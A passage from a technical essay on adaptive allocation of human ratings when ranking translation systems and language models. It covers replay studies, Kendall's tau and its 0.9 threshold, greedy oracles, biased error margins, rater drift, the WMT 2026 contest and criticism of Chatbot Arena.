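| Inverse rank | 0.951 | 0.885 | 0.934 |
| Confusion minimisation | 0.950 | 0.881 | 0.932 |
| Successive rejects | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.933 |
| Mostly the leader | 0.947 | 0.873 | 0.923 |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.943 | 0.898 | 0.928 |
| Boltzmann | 0.943 | 0.891 | 0.927 |

Every adaptive rule in the table ranked the top systems better than equal allocation did, and the adaptive rules differed little from one another. With 15 systems and weights of 1/rank², the pair in first and second place carries 35% of the total weight, so swapping those two systems lowers the weighted tau by 0.71. Inverse-rank sampling's gain of 0.027 is equivalent to avoiding that swap in about one run out of 26.

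In exchange, most rules ordered the lower-ranked systems less accurately. Fifteen systems make 105 pairs, and a plain tau of 0.892 means about 5.7 of them are in the wrong order, compared with 6.0 for inverse rank. The upper confidence bound rule did slightly better than equal allocation on both measures, probably because it spread its ratings more evenly than inverse rank did. A steeper rule, sampling by the inverse square of the rank, didn't help even at the top. It gave a weighted tau of 0.948 and a plain tau of only 0.853.

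The last column is the weighted tau between two runs of the same rule. It rose from 0.904 to 0.934 with inverse-rank sampling, so repeating the evaluation would be more likely to produce the same leaders. But the replay makes adaptive rules look somewhat more repeatable than they would be with unlimited inputs. With 15 systems, inverse-rank sampling gives the leader about 30% of the ratings, so the leader has ratings on all 570 inputs once the evaluator has spent about 22% of the full budget. From then on, its average is the same in every run and in the reference ranking. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge this cap on the number of ratings per system.

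Adaptive sampling also did little to make neighbouring systems statistically distinguishable. The average p-value between neighbours in the ranking was 0.472 with equal allocation and 0.453 with inverse rank. Many of these systems are so close that reallocating ratings cannot separate them at these budgets.

### Other goals, other orders, other data

The gains depend on which ranks matter most to the evaluator. When Zouhar and colleagues gave most of the weight to the top three systems, inverse-rank sampling raised the weighted tau from 0.905 to 0.926. When most of the weight was on the bottom of the list, inverse-rank sampling lowered it from 0.920 to 0.897. A rule that favoured the weakest systems reached only 0.922 in that case.

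These tests also roughly check the square-root theorem, which recommends sampling each system in proportion to the square root of its weight. For weights of 1/rank, the square-root rule scored 0.914 and the steeper inverse-rank rule 0.918, against 0.902 for equal allocation. For the top-three weights, the square-root rule scored 0.921, again slightly below inverse rank. An evaluator probably loses little by using inverse rank when the top systems matter most.

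The researchers then changed the order of the inputs. They put first the inputs that an automatic metric predicted to be hard, or those with the most predicted difficulty per unit of annotation time. The last column of the following table uses the additive model to fill in missing scores:

| Order of inputs | Equal numbers | Inverse rank, plain averages | Inverse rank, additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
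| Random | 0.924 | 0.951 | 0.950 |
| Easy first | 0.873 | 0.849 | 0.903 |
| Hard first | 0.928 | 0.939 | 0.951 |
| Hard per unit of time first | 0.942 | 0.949 | 0.962 |

With plain averages, inverse-rank sampling lowered the score for every non-random order. The additive model recovered most of the loss. The best combination used the cost-aware order, the additive model and adaptive sampling, and scored 0.962.

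By itself, sorting the inputs raised equal allocation from 0.924 to 0.942, nearly half of the total gain over equal allocation in random order. A translation team that finds adaptive sampling too complicated could get a good part of the benefit this way, but it would have to predict annotation times, which a replay can take from the finished contest.

To see whether the results extend beyond translation, Zouhar and colleagues generated artificial scores for 50 systems on 500 inputs, under four different assumptions about the scale and the noise. Inverse-rank sampling raised the weighted tau from 0.92–0.94 to 0.97–0.98 across the four. This cut the weighted share of swapped pairs by more than half, compared with about a third in the translation data. A larger gain is plausible because, with 50 systems, there are more weak ones to take ratings from. Boltzmann sampling and the upper confidence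 bound rule did no better than equal allocation on these scores.

The artificial data are a fairly easy test because they contain no interaction between systems and inputs. The four scenarios also differ less than described. Difficulty has a standard deviation of 1 on a 0-to-1 scale, so for a typical system about two thirds of the supposedly continuous scores are exactly 0 or 1.

### When random choice does as well

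In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) ran a replay in which the rule chose the input as well as the system. They used automatic scores instead of human ratings, covering 21 language models, five tasks and nine combinations of task and metric. The method borrows from computerised exams, which give each student questions near their level because very easy and very hard questions reveal little.

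Their procedure first estimates the difficulty of every input from 17 of the models. It then ranks the other four, starting with a few inputs for each. At every step it finds the neighbours in the ranking whose order is still uncertain, picks the model among them that offers the largest reduction in uncertainty per dollar, and tests it on the input closest to its estimated ability. The budget was the equivalent of 20 inputs per model. Balkır and colleagues compared this with two alternatives at the same cost: random choice of models and inputs, and a fixed subset of the inputs that had best separated the 17 models. These are some of the resulting values of Kendall's tau:

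| Task (metric) | Adaptive | Random | Fixed subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical articles (ROUGE-L) | 0.957 | 0.853 | 0.800 |
| Turkish–English translation (BLEU) | 0.760 | 0.563 | 0.933 |
| Truthful answers (judged by a language model) | 0.637 | 0.417 | 0.600 |
| Summaries of government reports (ROUGE-L) | 0.813 | 0.820 | 0.667 |
| Finding personal data in text (F1) | 0.673 | 0.717 | 0.800 |
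| Average of all nine combinations | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Random choice did as well as the adaptive method or better on the government reports and the personal-data task. For the personal-data task, Balkır and colleagues point to noisy inputs, where a single score is weak evidence of a model's ability and careful selection helps little. Noise doesn't explain the result on the government reports, whose inputs separated models better than those of any other task. The two methods differed there by only 0.007, far less than the variation between runs, so the result is best read as a tie. The adaptive method's advantage also shrank as the budget grew.

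The random baseline may also overstate the adaptive method's advantage, because it gave each model its own random inputs and differences in difficulty did not cancel between models. The fixed subset, which used the same inputs for every model, trailed the adaptive method by only 0.04 on average and beat it on four of the nine combinations. But when the researchers estimated difficulty from three developers' models and ranked models from three other developers, the fixed subset put the new models in nearly reverse order on both truthfulness metrics, while the adaptive method ranked them mostly correctly.

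The method's figure of 2% of the inputs excludes the evaluations needed to estimate difficulty. Balkır and colleagues ran the 17 models on every input at four settings, or 68 full evaluations, and calculate that the savings offset this after about 70 further ones. Developers who test new versions of a model every week can reach that number. The trade-off looks much worse with human ratings, especially for a contest like WMT, which prepares new texts each year and would have to estimate their difficulty again.

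### Automatic scores as a guide for human raters

An evaluator can also use automatic scores to decide which outputs people should rate. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues tested this idea on completed evaluations of 19 question-answering systems that had answered the same 1,000 questions. Human raters had judged whether each answer's cited evidence supported it, and an automatic judge had scored every answer.

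For each system, the researchers sorted the 1,000 answers by automatic score into ten groups of 100, then compared two ways of dividing 250 human labels between the groups. *Proportional* sampling takes labels in proportion to group size, so 25 from each group. *Score-guided* sampling takes more labels from the groups where the automatic scores predict mixed outcomes, similar to Neyman allocation. Under both designs, the system's estimated score is the average of the groups' human averages, weighted by group size.

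Score-guided sampling gave more precise estimates for 13 of the 19 systems. It halved the mean squared error for one system and raised it by 72% for another. In the second case, the automatic judge rated the answers in the top group as almost certain to be well supported, so the rule gave that group five of the 100 labels instead of 25. But people accepted only 77% of those answers, and the cut in labels made the group's contribution to the error more than six times as large.

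The evaluation then had to identify the best of the 19 systems:

| Method, with 250 labels per system | Pairs in the wrong order | Picks the best system | Share of the true top three found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 6.68% | 99.07% | 96.16% |
| Score-guided | 6.85% | 97.21% | 94.49% |
| Proportional pilot, then score-guided | 6.41% | 98.67% | 96.08% |
| Pilot, then a mixture of learned and score-guided | 5.99% | 99.40% | 95.86% |

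Score-guided sampling picked the wrong winner 2.79% of the time, compared with 0.93% for proportional sampling. With 100 labels per system, the error rates were 14.2% and 10.1%, respectively. With 350 labels, both were below 1%.

The designs in the last two rows use about a fifth of the labels for a proportional pilot. The design in the last row allocates the remaining labels by a compromise between the automatic judge's errors in the pilot and what the automatic scores predict. It ordered the most pairs correctly and picked the best system most often, but was slightly worse than plain proportional sampling at finding the top three. Evaluators could therefore reasonably choose different designs for a full leaderboard and for a shortlist of three.

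### Why more precise scores can rank worse

A ranking depends on the variance of the difference between two systems' scores:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when raters judge both systems on the same questions.

Suppose each system's score has a variance of 4 and the covariance between the two scores is 2. The difference has a variance of 4 + 4 − 4 = 4 and a standard deviation of 2. If the true gap is 4 points, the better system scores higher 97.7% of the time. Now suppose a new method lowers each variance to 3.5 but also lowers the covariance to 1. Both scores are more precise, but the difference has a variance of 5, and the better system scores higher only 96.3% of the time.

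Liu and colleagues found this effect in their replay. They had shuffled the questions into one list for all the systems so that the systems would share many labelled questions. But the number of labels that score-guided sampling took from each group varied by system, and the lost covariance accounted for about 80% of the increase in the average variance of a difference between systems.

But this wasn't the main reason for the wrong winners. In comparisons between the best system and its two closest rivals, most of the increase came from the systems' own variances. An average over 19 systems gives the worst system as much weight as the best, so a method can estimate 13 of them more precisely and still lose precision on the few that decide first place. When the researchers drew the questions separately for each system, score-guided sampling ordered slightly more pairs correctly than proportional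 sampling but picked the best system less often.

### Error margins after adaptive sampling

Adaptive sampling also biases the average scores, as *Pearmut* warns. Suppose a system's true score is 70 and a single rating has a standard deviation of 25 points. The evaluator collects ten ratings, drops the system if their average is below 70, and otherwise collects 90 more. Half the time the evaluator drops the system, with an average score of 63.7. In the other half, the first ten ratings average 76.3, and the next 90 bring the final average down to 70.6. Over many repetitions, the system's final scores average 67.2, nearly three points too low.

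In this example, if the evaluator knows the standard deviation, a standard 95% confidence interval still contains the true score 95% of the time, because a dropped system has few ratings and so a wide interval. Intervals become unreliable when the evaluator must estimate the standard deviation from the same ratings that guided the sampling.

Liu and colleagues measured how often confidence intervals contained the true score in designs where a pilot determined where the remaining labels went. When they averaged all the labels in each group, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system, partly because of bias of up to 1.8 percentage points. Another way of combining the same labels removed the bias, but its intervals still contained the true score only 85% to 93% of the time. Its variance estimates were right on average, but a few very large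 ones raised that average. The typical estimate was only 55% to 75% of the true value, so most evaluations reported margins that were too narrow. When the true variance replaced the estimates, coverage rose to between 94% and 95%.

Significance tests have a similar weakness. If an evaluator tests two equally good systems after each of five equal batches of ratings and stops at the first p-value below 5%, they will falsely declare a difference about 14% of the time. Zouhar and colleagues tried a rule that used p-values to choose which pairs of systems to rate next. Its average p-value, 0.412, was the lowest of all their rules, but its weighted tau, 0.869, was well below that of equal allocation. Pairs that looked significant by chance received no further ratings that could have corrected the error.

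As a simple precaution, the evaluator can use an adaptive rule only to find the finalists, then rate them on new inputs, with sample sizes fixed in advance, and calculate the published intervals from those new ratings alone. Liu and colleagues advise evaluators who have a similar, fully labelled dataset to replay the rule on it and check the coverage of their intervals before relying on them.

### The 2026 translation contest

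WMT adopted adaptive sampling for its 2026 contest. In its call for participants, WMT (2026) announced that people would evaluate every main submission except broken outliers, using "dynamic sampling" and the Pearmut annotation tool. The organisers would no longer use automatic scores to remove weak systems before the human evaluation, but they could still drop the worst unconstrained entries if there were too many. WMT's (2026) announcement for a companion task describes sampling weaker systems "less and less". The organisers' report on the contest is subtitled *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*.

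Replacing the automatic filter seems to be a clear improvement, because a filter excludes a system before anyone reads its output. Automatic scores can be far from human ones, as they were for Shy-hunyuan-MT's Icelandic results in 2025.

However, adaptive sampling needs many more inputs for the top-ranked systems. If the organisers of the 2025 Icelandic contest had divided its 7,676 ratings in proportion to inverse rank, the winner would have received about 2,160 and the last of the nineteen entries about 110. The contest had only about 200 segments, so raters would have had to score each of the winner's segments more than ten times to use up its share. With a small test set, adaptive sampling is mainly useful for reducing the total number of ratings.

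A live contest also can't show what equal allocation would have found, because the extra ratings of weak systems were never collected. To allow a comparison, organisers could have people rate every system on a random block of segments. This would also give every pair of systems some shared inputs rated under the same rule.

### Raters who grow stricter

A replay also cannot reproduce the drift in raters' standards that Zouhar and colleagues warn about in live adaptive evaluations. The raters in the 37 contests saw strong and weak systems about equally often, and a replay only changes which of their old ratings the rule uses.

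The harm depends on the rule. In the earlier example of successive rejects, the four systems ended with 63, 84, 126 and 126 ratings. Suppose raters become three points stricter after the first system is eliminated and another three points stricter after the second. The first system's average is unaffected, the second's falls by 0.75 points and the finalists' fall by 2.5. With the Icelandic scores, Erlendur would drop from 68.3 to about 67.6, behind GPT-4.1, which was eliminated earlier with 68.0. Ranking eliminated systems by the order in which they left avoids this error, but their published scores would still not be comparable.

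Inverse-rank sampling is less sensitive to changes in rater strictness because every system keeps receiving ratings until the end. The mix of outputs changes mainly after the warm-up, when the top three of 15 systems go from 20% of what raters see to about 55%. With 1,500 ratings, each system's five warm-up ratings are about a sixth of the total for the last-ranked system and 1% for the leader. If raters became six points stricter after the warm-up, the last system's average would be about one point too high relative to the leader's, which would hardly change the order.

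Adaptive sampling also conflicts with the advice to have one person rate all the systems' outputs for an input. The leader may be on its 400th input while the weakest system is on its 30th, so different people may rate the two systems' versions of the same text weeks apart. The 2026 contest's *contrastive* design helps because a rater judges several translations of the same text at once, a method that *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes. A change in the rater's standards then affects all of those translations, and an additive model can treat it as part of the text's difficulty.

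Judging translations side by side may create a different problem, since a minor error could lower a translation's score more next to two flawless versions than next to two poor ones. An adaptive rule mostly shows strong systems alongside other strong ones. Evaluators could check for both effects by mixing some early outputs into the last batches and having the same people rate them again. A drop in those scores would directly measure drift, and repeated ratings are worth paying for for this purpose.

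### Chatbot Arena

The best-known live ranking with uneven sampling is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The site rates each model by its wins and losses. Zouhar and colleagues list it among the evaluations that direct effort to the most uncertain comparisons. They consider it well suited to adaptive rules because votes between two weak models provide little information about which model is best.

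In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticise the site for letting some developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best result inflates scores even when nobody cheats. If 27 equally good versions each had a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points above the true value. Further votes would gradually reduce this error, and a rule that favours top-ranked models would collect them quickly, but the developer would still have had 27 chances at a high initial rating.

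Another objection is that extra votes for a leading model can help its developer stay ahead. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Any rule that favours strong models would produce some imbalance of this kind, so the figures alone don't prove favouritism. But developers can learn from the prompts that visitors send to their models. In the researchers' experiments, training on data from the site raised a model's performance on similar prompts by up to 112%. Extra ratings in a translation contest don't offer this advantage, because they come after the systems have submitted their output.

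Zouhar and colleagues conclude that public arenas with adaptive sampling need to be fully transparent about how they allocate votes. At a minimum, this would mean publishing the sampling rule, the number of votes for each model and the number of versions each developer tested privately. With this information, an outsider could judge how much of a model's lead might be due to luck or extra data.

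## Oracles and reference rankings as checks on claimed savings

Replays compare adaptive rules with a reference ranking, which stands in for the truth, and with an *oracle policy*, an allocation rule that can use ratings a real evaluator would not yet have paid for. The oracle's performance gives a rough idea of how well any rule could do at a given budget. A rule can match its oracle and still rank the systems wrongly, because the oracle is itself scored by its agreement with the reference.

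### Reading a saving

Many comparisons fix the budget and report the difference in Kendall's τ, which doesn't measure how many ratings a rule saves. In the earlier example, four systems have true scores 0.1 apart, with an interaction variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4. With 600 ratings per system, the expected τ is 0.74 with one rating per item and 0.67 with three. With 2,366 ratings per system, it is 0.94 and 0.90. The difference in τ almost halves, but at both budgets one rating per item needs 29% fewer ratings than three to reach the same expected τ.

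The saving is the difference in the number of ratings that two designs need to reach the same τ. In the example, reaching an average τ of 0.90 takes 1,690 ratings per system with one rating per item and 2,366 with three. On a graph of τ against budget, the saving is the horizontal distance between the two curves at that τ. It can't be calculated from the weighted taus in the translation replay, because they are averages over a range of budgets.

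An average τ of 0.90 doesn't guarantee a good ranking in any single evaluation. With four systems, one swapped pair lowers τ to 0.67, so an average of 0.90 means that up to three runs in ten contain a mistake. Someone who will run the evaluation only once may prefer to compare the budgets at which 95% of runs reach the target.

The two designs must also cost the same, counting warm-up ratings, pilots, input preparation and any earlier evaluations that a rule needs to estimate difficulty. The baseline should have every advantage that doesn't depend on the new rule. In Zouhar and colleagues' replay, sorting the inputs alone produced nearly half of the best combination's gain, so only the remaining 0.020 of weighted tau counts in favour of adaptive sampling.

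### Where the threshold of 0.9 comes from

Search-engine researchers often set the target at a τ of 0.9. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, report that many consider two rankings "effectively equivalent" at or above that value, and credit the idea to Voorhees's *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents* (2001).

The number is close to the τ between system rankings based on different raters' judgements. In an earlier NIST study, Voorhees had two more assessors re-judge a sample of the documents for each query. With three sets of judgements, one can pick an assessor at random for each query, rank all the search systems, and repeat with other picks. The assessors often disagreed about which documents were relevant, but the rankings hardly changed. The NIST slide *Consistency* gives a mean τ of 0.938 between the rankings.

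Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the study on a newer collection, with two of eight retrieval researchers re-judging each query. They obtained a τ of 0.897, and list 0.890 for the original study. The NIST figure is higher, probably because the original covered two collections. If replacing one competent assessor with another changes a ranking this much, a cheaper method that changes it no more is hard to distinguish from a change of assessor. This reasonably justifies the threshold, but the argument is only about noise in the reference and doesn't show that the rankings agree where it matters.

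Yilmaz and colleagues show how badly they can disagree. Using a 1999 search competition, they compared the official ranking with rankings based on only the first one or the first six documents that each system returned:

| Documents judged per system | τ, all systems | τ, ten best systems | τ, ten worst systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 | 0.733 | −0.378 | 0.955 |
| First 6 | 0.898 | 0.156 | 0.909 |

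The second row almost reaches the threshold, yet 19 of the 45 pairs among the ten best systems are in the wrong order. Sanderson and Soboroff (2007) also warn in *Problems with Kendall's Tau* that decisions based on such thresholds are less reliable than researchers had assumed.

Yilmaz and colleagues propose *AP correlation*, which compares each system only with those ranked above it. Suppose the true order of eight systems is 1 to 8. One method ranks them 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, and another ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 5, 6. Both rankings have five swapped pairs and a τ of 0.64, but the AP correlation is 0.24 for the first and 0.77 for the second. Unlike the weighted tau, AP correlation needs no choice of weights.

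If only the winner matters, a simpler check is how often a method finds it. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested three ways of turning people's votes into a ranking of 28 image-compression models. All three methods had an average τ of 0.921 with the official leaderboard, but they picked the right winner 75%, 85% and 99% of the time.

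### The greedy oracle

Zouhar and colleagues tested an oracle alongside their allocation rules. It starts with no ratings. At each step, it looks up every system's stored rating on the next input in the list. It tries adding each rating separately, recomputing the averages and the weighted tau between the resulting ranking and the reference. It keeps the rating that gives the highest tau, puts the others back, and repeats this until the budget runs out. The oracle is *greedy* because it takes the best immediate step without planning ahead.

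Suppose system A's true average is 80 and system B's is 70, but each has only one rating so far, 60 for A and 75 for B. The next stored ratings are 95 for A and 70 for B. Adding A's raises its average to 77.5 and corrects the order, while adding B's leaves the order wrong, so the oracle selects A's rating.

In the translation replay, this oracle reached a weighted tau of 0.951, the same as inverse-rank sampling. Zouhar and colleagues also ran versions of it that aimed at other rankings:

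| Where the weight lies | Equal numbers | Best real rule | Greedy oracle | Share of the oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/rank² | 0.924 | 0.951 | 0.951 | all |
| 1/rank | 0.902 | 0.918 | 0.923 | about 75% |
| Top three | 0.905 | 0.926 | 0.930 | about 85% |
| Bottom of the list | 0.920 | 0.922 | 0.933 | about 15% |

The oracle only approximates the true upper limit, and a rule can beat it, so the first row doesn't rule out improving on inverse-rank sampling.

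### Why the best allocation is hard to find

Finding the best allocation is difficult even when every rating is known in advance. Zouhar and colleagues prove that the problem is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They show that a fast method for always finding the best allocation could also quickly solve the knapsack problem, a standard NP-hard problem. The task there is to choose items of different weights and values to get the most value into a bag with a weight limit.

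Suppose a bag holds 5 kilograms, and three items weigh 2, 3 and 4 kilograms and are worth 3, 4 and 5 dollars. The best choice is the first two items, worth 7 dollars together. The equivalent evaluation has one group of systems for each item. Each group has one good system and as many rivals as the item is worth in dollars, so there are 3, 4 and 5 rivals and 15 systems in total. The groups' scores are so far apart that only the order within each group is in doubt.

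All the rivals in a group always get the same score, say 50. The good system's stored ratings put its average above 50 only after exactly the right number of extra ratings. For the 2-kilogram item, the ratings could be 40, 50, 70 and 20, which give running averages of 40, 45, 53.3 and 45. Two ratings beyond the first put the system ahead of its three rivals, and one or three don't. (Later ratings, which the budget doesn't reach, make it truly better.)

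With a budget of 20 ratings, every system gets one and five are left over. The best use of those five is to give two to the good system in the first group and three to the good system in the second, which corrects seven pairs. Choosing where the extra ratings go is equivalent to the knapsack problem.

The greedy oracle fails on this example. Once every system has one rating, no single further rating corrects any pair, because each good system needs at least two more. All the options therefore score equally, and the oracle may use all five ratings on rivals and correct nothing. Zouhar and colleagues note that the greedy solution can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

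Something similar seems to happen with real data. With easy inputs first and plain averages, the greedy oracle scored 0.649, against 0.873 for equal allocation. A system's average falls as it moves on to harder inputs, so a good system that has reached them can drop behind weaker ones that have not. The order recovers only after the weaker systems have also been rated on many hard inputs, which no single rating can achieve. With inputs sorted by difficulty per unit of time, the oracle and equal allocation both scored 0.942, while the upper confidence bound rule scored 0.960. A rule that scores close to this oracle may therefore be far from the best possible, and some rules may beat the oracle.

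### Luck that no rule can use

A perfect oracle, by contrast, would set a standard that no real rule could meet, because it could read every candidate rating and pick the one whose random error happens to help. A real rule has to choose before it sees any of them. If 15 systems are waiting for their next rating, the largest of the 15 errors is on average about 1.7 standard deviations above zero.

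Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, studied how to spend a limited labelling budget on dialogues in which three people had labelled the emotion in each utterance. The task was to predict all three labels for the next utterance from some of the labels for the current one. The budget averaged one label per utterance, so a rule could buy none for some utterances and up to three for others. Their rule estimated, from information available before labelling, how much each additional label would improve the prediction, and bought the most useful ones first.

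Wen and colleagues compared this rule with two yardsticks. The *clairvoyant oracle* chose labels by how much they would improve the prediction of the outcomes that actually occurred. The other yardstick, which they call *retrospective headroom*, was the same kind of model as their rule, but fitted to the outcomes of the test data. The following table shows the improvement over equal allocation in log-likelihood, a score that rises when the prediction gave a higher probability to what happened:

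| Dialogues | Their rule | Same kind of model, fitted to the outcomes | Clairvoyant oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 0.094 | 0.113 | 0.268 |
| M3ED | 0.119 | 0.128 | 0.289 |
| EmoWOZ | −0.021 | 0.007 | 0.124 |

On the first two datasets, the rule achieved 35% and 41% of the clairvoyant oracle's gain, but 83% and 93% of the headroom. Much of the oracle's advantage was luck or information that the rule's model could not capture. On EmoWOZ, the oracle's gain of 0.124 was a misleading sign of room for a better rule, because even a model fitted to the outcomes gained almost nothing. The real rule did worse than equal allocation.

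Wen and colleagues warn that the second yardstick uses outcomes nobody has when the labels are bought, so it is neither an upper limit nor a forecast of what a rule will achieve. They advise practitioners to test a rule by cross-validation on calibration data first. The headroom also depends on the model. With a crude model, it may be so small that a rule achieves nearly all of it, so a share of 93% doesn't prove that the rule is good. The published shares are for the most favourable of the five budgets tested. At the other four, the rule achieved between 49% and 82% of the headroom on these two datasets.

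Zouhar and colleagues' greedy oracle also sees ratings before choosing which to collect, so the same objection applies to rankings. A fairer benchmark would be a rule that is given the systems' true averages and noise levels but must choose which ratings to collect without seeing them first. The gap between a real rule and this benchmark would measure the efficiency lost by having to learn the ranking. The remaining gap to a perfect oracle would be due to luck.

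### A reference that contains the ratings under test

The reference ranking can also be wrong. In the running example, if two systems have a true gap of 0.1 and the reference uses 600 single ratings of each, the variance formula implies that the reference puts them in the wrong order about 22% of the time. A rule that finds the correct order in such a case is scored as wrong.

A replay also takes its ratings from the same pool that produced the reference. When the budget reaches the size of the pool, every rule agrees perfectly with the reference, even one that chooses at random. Below that point, the shared ratings still inflate the agreement:

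| Shared inputs rated | Order is truly correct | Agrees with a reference from 600 inputs that include these | Agrees with a reference from 600 new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 65% | 71% | 58% |
| 300 | 71% | 79% | 62% |
| 600 | 78% | 100% | 66% |

This inflation can favour adaptive rules. Suppose that equal allocation gives the top two systems 150 ratings each, and an adaptive rule gives them all 600. Against the usual reference, the adaptive rule appears to raise the chance of ranking the two correctly by 29 percentage points, from 71% to 100%. The true improvement is 13 points, and the rest comes from copying the reference's errors. Zouhar and colleagues' replay could have this problem, because inverse-rank sampling soon uses up the leader's stored ratings.

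Collecting more ratings from the same people doesn't correct for opinions they share. Parry and colleagues found that the overall ranking of search systems was stable under new assessors, but some systems, often ones built on or trained with commercial language models, did much worse. They also scored the new assessors' choices against the original judgements, as they would a search system's. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards putting the most relevant results first, people reached about 0.81 and the leading systems 0.78 to 0.80. Differences between systems at that level may mainly reflect how well each one fits the original assessors' tastes. Researchers have heavily reused the 2019 test collection they used, so developers have had years to adapt to it.

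### Held-out ratings

One remedy is to split the stored ratings, let the rules draw from one part and compute the reference from the other. The last column of the table shows the effect. Agreement falls below the true accuracy because the reference makes independent mistakes. If a rule orders a pair correctly with probability P and the reference does so with probability R, the pair's expected contribution to τ is

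(2P − 1) × (2R − 1)

A rule that orders every pair more reliably than another therefore still gets the higher score, as long as the reference is right more often than wrong. However, the differences in score shrink, and with R at 78% they are 56% of their true size.

Splitting the data makes the reference less accurate, since it uses only half of them. If the same people rated both halves, their lasting preferences also affect both, so it is better to split by rater as well as by input where the data allow it.

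Some researchers split the inputs in half, measure the agreement between small samples and extrapolate to the full size. Urbano and Marrero tested this on simulated search evaluations, fitting an exponential curve to 2,000 random splits. When the two samples could contain the same topics, the estimated τ was about 0.055 too high. When they shared no topics, the estimates were still clearly biased, probably because the curve had the wrong shape. Urbano and Marrero's own pair-by-pair estimators were more accurate than either version.

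An independent evaluation can also serve as the reference. Aczel and colleagues used public leaderboards for two of their vote sources and the ranking from all votes for the others. To check the full-vote rankings, they confirmed that all three methods gave the same winner on the full data. This is weak evidence, because the methods used the same votes and an unlucky sample would skew all three results.

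### Simulated truth and repeated runs

With simulated ratings, the true ranking is known by design. Urbano and Marrero's simulator starts from a real competition and generates scores on new topics, keeping each system's distribution of scores and the correlations between systems. It sets each system's true average to its average in the original data. Researchers can then run a rule on thousands of realistic evaluations and compare its ranking with the true one instead of a noisy estimate. This wouldn't reveal errors in the original judgements, because the simulator carries them over unchanged.

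Simulations can also show whether a strange result comes from the method. In one of Wen and colleagues' datasets, revealing the fifth of five labels made the predictions worse, although additional information can't harm an ideal predictor. They simulated data for which they could calculate each label's true value exactly. With panels of three, an additional label made the fitted predictions worse in four of five simulations with 300 training examples and in none with 3,000. The estimated label values were also consistently too low, so a rule that buys labels based on them can stop too early.

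Rankings can be checked without a reference by repeating the evaluation, as in the stable ranking probability used for translation, though a stable ranking can still be wrong. Repeats are also harder to simulate after adaptive sampling, in which pairs are selected for comparison based on earlier answers. Aczel and colleagues estimated stability by *bootstrapping*, drawing raters at random from the data, with repetition, to create 10,000 artificial versions of each study (1,000 for the largest). They advise caution with the results for two datasets in which the original researchers had selected pairs adaptively. A real repeat would have produced different early answers and therefore different pairs, but the bootstrap can only reuse the pairs from the first study.
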